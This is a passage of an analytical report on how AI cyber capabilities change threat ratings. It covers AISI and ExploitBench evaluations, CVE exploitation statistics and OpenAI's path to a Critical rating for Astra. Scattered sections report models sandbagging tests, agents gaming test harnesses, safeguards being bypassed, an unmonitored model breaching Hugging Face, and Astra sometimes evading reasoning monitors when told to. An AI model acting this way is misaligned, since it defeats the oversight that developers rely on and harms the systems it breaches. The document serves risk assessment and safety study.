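AISI also grades narrower tasks, each testing a particular skill, by the experience a person would need to complete them, which makes the results easier to relate to a threat ranking. The four levels are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks need less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically need more than ten. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

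The expertise entry in an attack potential score also describes the person an attack requires, so these levels are a natural guide for updating it. But an agent that can solve expert tasks one at a time may not be able to carry out an expert's whole operation. If an agent gets each of 32 steps right 96% of the time and can't retry, it will complete all 32 only 27% of the time, compared with 72% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A small improvement in skill can therefore sharply increase the number of complete attacks.

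Another measure is how long a task would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. The newer estimate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, while the older one implies less than threefold.

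Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, but none at the top level, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels. Neither model's score fell steadily as the difficulty rose, so how hard a task is for people may not reliably predict how hard it is for an AI model. Because GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenges, a team still has some reason to assume that the expertise needed for comparable attacks is scarce.

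### Writing exploits for browser flaws

CVSS lowers the score of flaws that have no public exploit code, so it matters whether AI can write the missing exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested this on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs code from web pages. Each agent received a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The benchmark awards credit for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Google values this work enough to offer $10,000 for the first full exploit of each flaw.

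In May 2026, the eight publicly available models could often crash the browser engine but almost never take control of it. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 reached the final stage, on one flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached that stage on 18 of the 41 flaws.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The worry was reasonable because Lee and Brumley had put the test materials and the public models' attempts online. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra gained full control on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it generated far less text.

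Astra also found two flaws during this test that nobody had reported, and used them in an exploit. It can't have memorised these from public sources, so leaked answers can't account for everything it did, though they may have contributed to its perfect score on the original benchmark.

Contamination also matters less for some ratings than for others. If a model has memorised an exploit for a known flaw, an attacker can still use it against a company that hasn't installed the patch, but memorisation doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has described. A team should therefore give more weight to results on the fresh flaws when it rates attacks that use a secret flaw, like the one on the build server.

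OpenAI's experts also led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a file in the browser was enough to give the attacker control outside the browser's protections, and an ordinary user could gain full control of the operating system. These findings contributed to OpenAI rating Astra's cyber capability as Critical. They show that Astra can do such work, but a few successes chosen and led by experts don't show how often it would succeed.

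The published scores reflect the access that OpenAI grants to approved defenders, and the ordinary version of Astra is more restricted. For browser flaws with a public patch, the lack of public exploit code is now poor protection against anyone with unrestricted access to a model this capable.

### The attacker's budget

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how much effort the tester puts in. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a very small budget, using a freely available model and 36 tasks from a hacking contest for high school students. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 58%.

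They then gave a hypothetical attacker eight GPU-hours, or eight hours on one AI chip, costing less than $36. The attacker could use this for more attempts, longer attempts, revised instructions, further training or a better workflow, but had no help from experts or stronger models. The success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 80%. Having the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked best.

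The gain was largest when the agent could start again after failing. To calculate the value of retries, suppose an agent has solved a task in *c* of *n* recorded runs. The chance that at least one of *k* runs would succeed is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance of succeeding in one attempt, but an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

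Whether an attacker gets five attempts depends on the target. An attacker with a copy of a program can experiment in private until the money runs out, but on a live system, a few failures might lock an account or alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two cases separately. In a threat ranking, the software company might assume many attempts for a flaw in build software that anyone can download, and only one or two for guessing the login to an employee's account.

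Older results on the same contest tasks show how much the tester's effort can matter. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a 95% success rate with simple tools, better instructions and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%, though differences between the models may explain part of that gap. AISI's comparison avoids this problem because it kept the model the same. With better software around it, the model reached the same success rate using about 13% as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

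A test with a low token limit can miss a capability completely. AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast task lengths were doubling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a typical run as a failure.

A rating such as "an attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra could do this" is therefore incomplete. A more useful entry would be "GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, about $170 and 15 hours per attempt, starting inside the network, with nobody responding to alerts." Readers can then compare the cost with an attacker's budget. An amateur at RAND's lowest level, with up to $1,000, could pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra but only two of GPT-6 Astra. Because the same break-in costs about 60% less with the newer version, the budget in a rating can become outdated even when AI can carry out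 only the same attacks as before.

### Misleading successes and failures

AISI's tests had no human defenders, which is the main reason to be cautious about the agents' successes. In the April test, the agent wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the test can't show how an agent would perform if it had to avoid attention. Zero Energy added automated protection but still had nobody to investigate. A company with a good security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and disconnect the affected machines, but one that checks its alerts only once a week probably wouldn't.

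The model an attacker can use also differs from the tested one in its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long attack would probably need many such requests. But by late 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a team shouldn't treat safeguards as a permanent barrier.

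A success can also be fake if the agent attacks the testing system instead of doing the task. Lee and Brumley designed their automatic scoring to resist this, and OpenAI uses decoy targets to check for it.

Failures are even harder to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second AISI network, which simulated an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

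A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag subtly when told to, but it saw none do so unprompted in its tests of models released up to October 2025. Its detection methods worked well on small models and less well on a larger one doing a complex task. This evidence is more than a year old, and newer models may be better at hiding what they can do.

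Sandbagging seems an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, because the model also trailed Astra in Irregular's tests and on the fresh browser flaws. In general, though, one genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, while repeated failures may only mean that the tester spent too little or the model didn't try. A team should therefore be quicker to raise a rating after a success than to lower one after a failure.

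### From a test result to a rating

A test like AISI's can change the entries for time, expertise and cost, but it doesn't change how an attacker gets access, whether the defenders notice, or whether anyone wants to attack. For example, suppose the team uses the car industry's points scale and rates the window of opportunity as difficult, because an attacker must get into the software company's internal network to reach the build server. Once inside, an expert would need up to six months to find and exploit a flaw.

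| Factor | Human expert | GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, if few people can get it | Equally capable model that anyone can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 33 (very low feasibility) | 20 (low) | 13 (high) |

The time score falls to zero because the median run took less than a day. The equipment score follows ENISA's rule that tools with controlled distribution count as bespoke. The expertise score is a judgement call, because the agents worked alone but someone had to set them up, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. The table assumes a proficient person. If a layman could do it, the middle total would be 17, or medium feasibility.

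The rating changes most when a model of the same ability becomes freely available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, trailed the best models on AISI's cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in capability. The company could reasonably plan for the last column without assuming it already applies.

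In the company's original table, opportunists had a 0.5 chance of access to the build server and a 0.1 chance of attempting the attack. Suppose they obtain a model that always finds a way in, which is the most pessimistic reading of AISI's result. If nobody stops them, the yearly chance of harm would be 5% and the risk would be $100,000, so the build server would rank first.

If the company's monitoring stops three-quarters of these attacks, the risk is $25,000 and the build server ranks second, behind the $30,000 risk from stolen passwords. But if the low cost of an attack also doubles the chance that someone tries, the risk rises to $50,000 and the build server ranks first again. The company needs records of real attacks to find out whether attackers are trying more often, because tests on a simulated network can't measure that.

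## Records of which vulnerabilities are exploited

If AI has made attacks easier, attackers should be exploiting more of the publicly known software flaws. In 2026 the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%. The count of exploited flaws is less reliable than it looks, which weakens both the view that these figures show skill never mattered much and the view that they show danger has doubled.

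### The CVE list, the KEV catalogue and EPSS

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each publicly reported flaw an identifier, and people usually call the entries CVEs. The non-profit MITRE manages the list and CISA oversees it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NVD copies each entry within about an hour, and its analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). A CVE entry shows only that someone has reported a flaw, and most reported flaws are never used in a known attack.

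CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA started it in 2021 and gave federal agencies deadlines for patching the listed flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, which keeps the catalogue short. The security company VulnCheck maintains a larger catalogue, and many of the 2026 figures come from it.

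For each CVE, FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily forecast of the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on past exploitation activity makes the forecast, using information such as the vendor, the flaw's age and whether exploit code is public. EPSS makes no explicit assumption about attacker skill, but the model can learn an implicit one from its training data. If attackers used to ignore flaws without public exploit code and AI now lets them exploit those flaws, the forecasts will probably stay too low until the new attacks appear in that data.

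### The case for following observed attacks

Many practitioners think ratings should follow what attackers do rather than what they could do in theory. Severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws attackers exploit. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, found evidence of exploitation for only 626 (1.2%) of the 54,012 flaws scored 9.0 or higher. Of the 1,733 flaws known to be exploited, 188 scored below 7.0, so a company that patched only flaws scored 7.0 or higher would have missed them. Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise after an attack, so the scores teams first saw may have been an even worse guide.

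In June, CISA (2026) replaced its CVSS requirement with a directive that has agencies defer lower-risk flaws. ExecutiveGov lists the directive's four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. In the worst case, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

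Only one of the four criteria concerns observed attacks. The automation criterion concerns capability, like the Automatable metric in CVSS, so its answer could change before anyone records an attack. This seems a sensible compromise, because a team that waits for a listing relies on someone else being attacked first. That works reasonably well for mass attacks but not for a secret flaw used against one company's build server.

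### Two readings of a steady share

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU, another tracker, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts exceed FIRST's mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, cited by Trend Micro (2026). VulnCheck describes the exploited share as stable at about 1.4%, with 1,363 catalogue entries so far in 2026.

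Attackers' skill may never have been the main limit on exploitation. If a shortage of skilled attackers had protected most flaws and AI had ended that shortage, the share of flaws exploited should have risen.

The other reading is based on the number of exploited flaws. If 1.4% of CVEs were exploited in both years, there would have been about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026. If the software company's products accounted for 1% of all CVEs, it would have had about 7 exploited flaws to deal with in 2025 and 14 in 2026.

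The two calculations matter for different ratings. If the share is steady, the average new flaw is no more likely to be exploited than before, so the company has no reason to raise every flaw's score. But the threat "an attacker gets in through a known flaw" covers all of them. Unless the company patches faster, that threat has become more likely and should move up relative to, say, stolen passwords.

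The first reading is also too strong, because the share depends on how fast people find flaws as well as how fast attackers use them. The table starts from 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and shows three possible outcomes for 2026.

| Exploited flaws in 2026 | Share of 100,222 | A possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 670 | 0.7% | Attackers were already using as many flaws as they could or wanted to |
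| 1,400 | 1.4% | Exploitation grew as fast as the supply of flaws |
| 2,700 | 2.7% | AI helped attackers more than it helped the people reporting flaws |

If attackers' skill had been the limit and AI had not helped them, the same people would have faced twice as many flaws, and the share exploited should have fallen towards 0.7%. A steady share on its own could therefore mean either that skill was never the limit or that AI eased that limit about as quickly as it sped up the discovery of flaws.

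### Did the number of exploited flaws double?

The evidence is mixed. In August, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity discussed his half-year report on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), and the hosts summarised the number of exploited flaws as not growing from year to year. The report counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines listings from VulnCheck, CISA and others, had 674 for the first eight months.

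To get from there to 1,363 by mid-November, the catalogues would have had to add about as many flaws in ten weeks as in the previous eight months. Either exploitation jumped in the autumn or the figures follow different counting rules. The comparison with 2025 is also uncertain. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reposts VulnCheck's count of 422, which would make 1,363 a threefold rise. But the 422 were all new flaws published in 2025, while the 1,363 may include older ones.

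Google's narrower count does show growth. It recorded 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. A substantial rise in 2026 therefore seems likely, but "twice as many" is inferred from the steady share rather than counted directly.

The total number of CVEs isn't a stable basis for comparison either. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the 2026 growth to AI-assisted searches, but APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites organisations clearing backlogs, more security advisories on GitHub, and the growing amount of software. More organisations can now issue identifiers too, which is one reason Zero Day Clock doesn't divide exploited flaws by published ones. Trend Micro reports that the share of new CVEs rated critical has roughly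 halved as the total has grown. If many of the additional CVEs are minor, exploitation of serious ones could have become more common without changing the overall share of CVEs that are exploited.

### How AI-found flaws differ

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared flaws that AI had probably found with other CVEs. The main difference was that more of the likely AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50% of them did, compared with 26% of the others.

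Google rated 58% of the likely AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk. Of the remaining flaws, it rated 28% as medium and 69% as low. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium. AI-assisted searches therefore found proportionally fewer low-risk flaws, but not proportionally more of the most dangerous ones.

Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers tend to point their agents at critical infrastructure rather than scan broadly. It also warns that public data undercounts AI's discoveries. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what defenders should expect to patch than of what AI is inherently good at finding.

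Attackers don't seem to favour vulnerabilities found by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

In one of Google's examples, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software that attackers could exploit without logging in. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within seven days.

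### Time from disclosure to attack

Flaws that were already public, like BeyondTrust's, account for most of the growth in exploitation that Google saw. Attackers exploited roughly 2.5 of them a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026. Zero-day exploitation rose from eight flaws a month to 11, and much of that rise came from August alone, which had 22. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed. That would fit the laboratory results on browser flaws.

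Published figures for how long attackers take to exploit a vulnerability vary widely. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA. CrowdSec (2026), in *What 500,000 servers saw*, used attacks detected on its users' servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, covered Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026.

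| Data | Within a week of publication | Median |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue, 1,732 flaws (Heaton) | 25% | 242 days |
| VulnCheck's catalogue, first half of 2026 (Poireault) | – | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Attacks on servers, 332 flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 (CrowdSec) | 63% | – |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec) | 71% | – |

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of flaws and dates. CISA's catalogue began in 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 would show a delay of at least six years even if attackers used it immediately. CrowdSec detects a flaw once it has a rule for it, which probably favours flaws that get attention early. A team can treat the difference between a 2025 figure and a 2026 figure as a speed-up only if both come from the same source.

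VulnCheck's figures allow such a comparison, and the results are mixed. The median time to exploitation fell by a third, but the share of flaws exploited on or before their publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days, a number Garrity describes as steady. The drop in the median therefore seems to come mainly from flaws exploited after the first month, rather than from a general rush to exploit new ones.

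Public exploit code still seems to matter. KIberblick cites data from the security company CrowdStrike showing that, among attacks for which such code was available, 88% began within 48 hours of its release. If attackers could easily have had AI write the code, more of them would presumably have started earlier. This somewhat supports keeping the Exploit Maturity discount in CVSS, at least for the attackers CrowdStrike can see.

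### A test of whether complex flaws are catching up

A more direct sign that AI was replacing skill would be a growing share of High complexity flaws among those exploited. The figures from VulnCheck, Google and Heaton don't settle this, because they sort exploited flaws by age, type, product or severity. A study could do so with existing records:

1. Take all CVEs from several years and use the Attack Complexity rating that each had on its publication day, under a single version of CVSS.
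2. Follow every flaw for the same period, such as 180 days, so that older flaws don't have more time to be exploited.
3. For each year, divide the share of High complexity flaws among those exploited by their share among all CVEs.

Suppose 10% of all CVEs are High complexity but only 4% of exploited ones are, a ratio of 0.4. If AI is removing the obstacle that complexity poses, the ratio should rise towards 1. A ratio helps because AI may also be changing which flaws people report. If that raised the share of complex flaws in both groups by the same proportion, the ratio would not change.

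The researchers would also need to compare similar products and separate flaws with public exploit code from those without. A rise among flaws without public code would be the most persuasive result, since published code can make a complex attack easy without any AI. There are just enough exploited flaws for a first attempt, about 670 in one year and 1,363 in the next. At that size, a rise from 4% to 6% would be barely distinguishable from chance, so splitting the data further would need several years of records.

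### What else limits attackers and defenders

Attackers may not need more flaws, because so many old ones still work. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the KEV flaws detected on their systems, and were taking longer than before, according to *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026). Zero Day Clock's data showed attackers still trying flaws published in 2017 and 2018 in early September 2026. An attacker who can get in through an old flaw gains little from an AI model that finds new ones. Such a model could matter much more to a company that patches well, because it could weaken the protection that patching has provided.

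Defenders also face a growing backlog of flaws to fix. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. In the eight weeks to that date, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger.

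These figures probably make the situation look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the ledger, which also omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and 629 findings confirmed as patched. The patched share would then be about 12%, much higher than 217 out of 37,966, but roughly 4,500 flaws would still be open.

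An unpatched flaw known only to its finder and the developers does no harm until an attacker finds it too. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But Anthropic has marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, and Garrity had warned that others would find the same flaws if they went unfixed for long. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers with similar tools can too.

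Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives developers 30 days before the company discloses a high or critical severity flaw and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. This limits how long users remain unaware of a flaw that attackers might also find, but if developers miss the deadline, attackers could learn of it before there is a patch. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have gone further since October by asking people to report low and medium severity flaws in public from the start, so that more volunteers can help.

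### Why the records are late, incomplete and partly false

A flaw enters a catalogue only after someone has noticed an attack, reported it and persuaded the catalogue's owner. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) gives an example of the delay. VulnCheck set up decoy installations of OpenEMR, a medical records system, and attackers began using five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE identifiers on 8 November. By 4 December, almost four weeks later and after more than 1,000 recorded attacks, CISA's catalogue still listed none of OpenEMR's flaws, so a clinic that patched only what CISA listed would have had no warning.

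Other attacks never enter the records, including unnoticed intrusions through secret flaws and attacks on software that a company wrote for itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned in its review of zero-days in 2025 that its data may not include all exploitation and that investigators keep discovering past incidents. The most skilled attackers are probably the hardest to detect, so the records are least complete for the attacks where scarce expertise used to matter most.

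Better detection can also make exploitation appear to increase. CrowdSec became a source for VulnCheck's catalogue in 2025 and was among the sources with the largest increases in first reports of attacks. Some of the flaws it reported might have gone unrecorded a year earlier.

False entries inflate the count of published vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. These still reached NVD, one with the maximum severity score of 10. Some real bugs that aren't security flaws also get CVEs. According to Jericho (2026), the Linux kernel team, the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025, knowingly assigns them to bugs that may turn out to be harmless, because it considers that any bug could be a security bug.

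False entries would have to be very common to change the exploited share much. If 10% of the 2026 total were invalid, the share would rise only from 1.4% to 1.5%. False entries can distort individual ratings more. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for prominent flaws, and that many repositories advertised as exploits contain no exploit code. A team that counts such a repository as public exploit code will wrongly raise the flaw's score.

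On 12 August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernising its National Vulnerability Database, posing 30 questions with a deadline of 13 October. It described periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repairs as increasingly inadequate, and said it wanted a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system.

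Automation would help with the volume, but it could spread invented flaws faster if nobody checks them first. The records would be much more useful for re-rating threats with two small additions. NIST could show each flaw's original score next to its current one, and catalogues could give the date of the earliest known attack as well as the date of listing. Researchers could then measure whether attackers are getting faster and whether flaws that once took rare skill to exploit still do.

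## How AI developers re-rate their models at capability thresholds

Catalogues of exploited flaws change only after an attack, but AI developers try to re-rate a model earlier, when it becomes able to do something dangerous. Many use capability thresholds. The developer describes a level of ability in advance, tests new models against it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. In 2026, OpenAI gave a model its highest cybersecurity rating for the first time. Anthropic, the first company to publish a policy of this kind, stopped promising ever stricter safeguards for future levels and began publishing regular risk reports.

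### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

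- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High-rated model. A Critical-rated model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified which safeguards would be good enough. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

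The two levels describe what a model can do without safeguards, while the decision to release it depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI could therefore rate Astra Critical and release it two days later without contradicting itself. For a security team, "Critical" means that an attacker with unrestricted access to the model, which most users don't have, would be very dangerous.

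OpenAI also compares some models with a fixed baseline. It rates a model High for biology if the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, small gains could add up without any model reaching the threshold. For example, three successive models that each gave an attacker 30% more help than the last would together more than double that help. A security team can miss a gradual increase in the same way if it checks each new rating only against the last one.

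Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and EU rules, treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because better tools and instructions may bring out more. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible default, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested.

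### Astra's path to Critical

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach High for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI released the first model it "treated as High" in February 2026. "Treated" may mean that OpenAI was being cautious and had no proof the model had reached that level. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High until the summer.

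OpenAI announced the next steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*. Two events led to the August changes. In the second, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | Evidence | What changed |
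|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Internal tests over the previous few days, and expert assessments | OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent |
| 18 August | Its safeguards and its framework need to go further | The early evidence on Astra, and the Hugging Face breach | It required monitoring for more models, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold |
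| 28 August | That training run can go ahead | New safety and security requirements were in place | It restarted the run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, but its safeguards are good enough for release | More tests, and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | It released Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to approved users |

The evidence for the final rating was strong but doesn't exactly match the definition. The first condition requires exploits for "many" critical systems "without human intervention". The successes OpenAI reported were against one hardened browser, one hardened operating system and one browser engine, and its experts led some of the assessments. OpenAI summarised the finding as an ability to work "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly weaker claim. OpenAI didn't specify which of the two conditions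 Astra had met, though its summary resembles the first.

The rating is still defensible, because a model that can break a well-defended browser can probably break many other things, and waiting for proof on "many" systems would have delayed the safeguards. But another developer could have stopped at High given the same results, so ratings from different companies are hard to compare even when their thresholds are worded similarly.

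### What the rating changed in practice

Much of the slowdown in training came from the Hugging Face breach. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then suspended some training for two weeks while it strengthened security. The evidence about Astra led to further restrictions. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it used tools, and on 18 August a "significant number" of Astra and cyber tasks were still on hold.

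It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and some Astra training continued under the new rules. The large run restarted four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI could reply that the promise applied only until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it began doing on the day it first suspected that Astra was Critical. The promise didn't specify how thoroughly anyone had to test those safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the 2025 version on similar grounds, arguing that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

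The August changes also exposed a weakness in tying safeguards to ratings. A developer that rates a model too low may also leave out the monitoring that would have revealed the mistake. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

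OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring at a lower level of capability. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Because that is a lot to use on every model, developers want to reserve some safeguards for those with high ratings.

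Monitoring can also become less reliable as models improve. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined than Sol to break rules on its own, and its alignment tests suggested that Astra was less inclined to do so. Still, a safeguard that worked on the last model may work less well on the next, so developers need to re-rate their safeguards as well as their models.

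### The framework OpenAI promised to rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It doesn't appear to have published the new version. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page don't include a new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains its current protections from training to release but doesn't set new thresholds.

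The September post shows where OpenAI may be heading. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any leading-edge reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which is a detailed argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Stronger safeguards under the 2025 framework depend on a test result, whereas the new proposal would require an assessment whenever a developer decided to continue such a run. The developer would then have to consider the risk even if its tests had missed a new ability.

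### Why Anthropic moved to regular reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If the company couldn't put the next set in place in time, it would pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language implying a pause. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing safeguards, but now presents many stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

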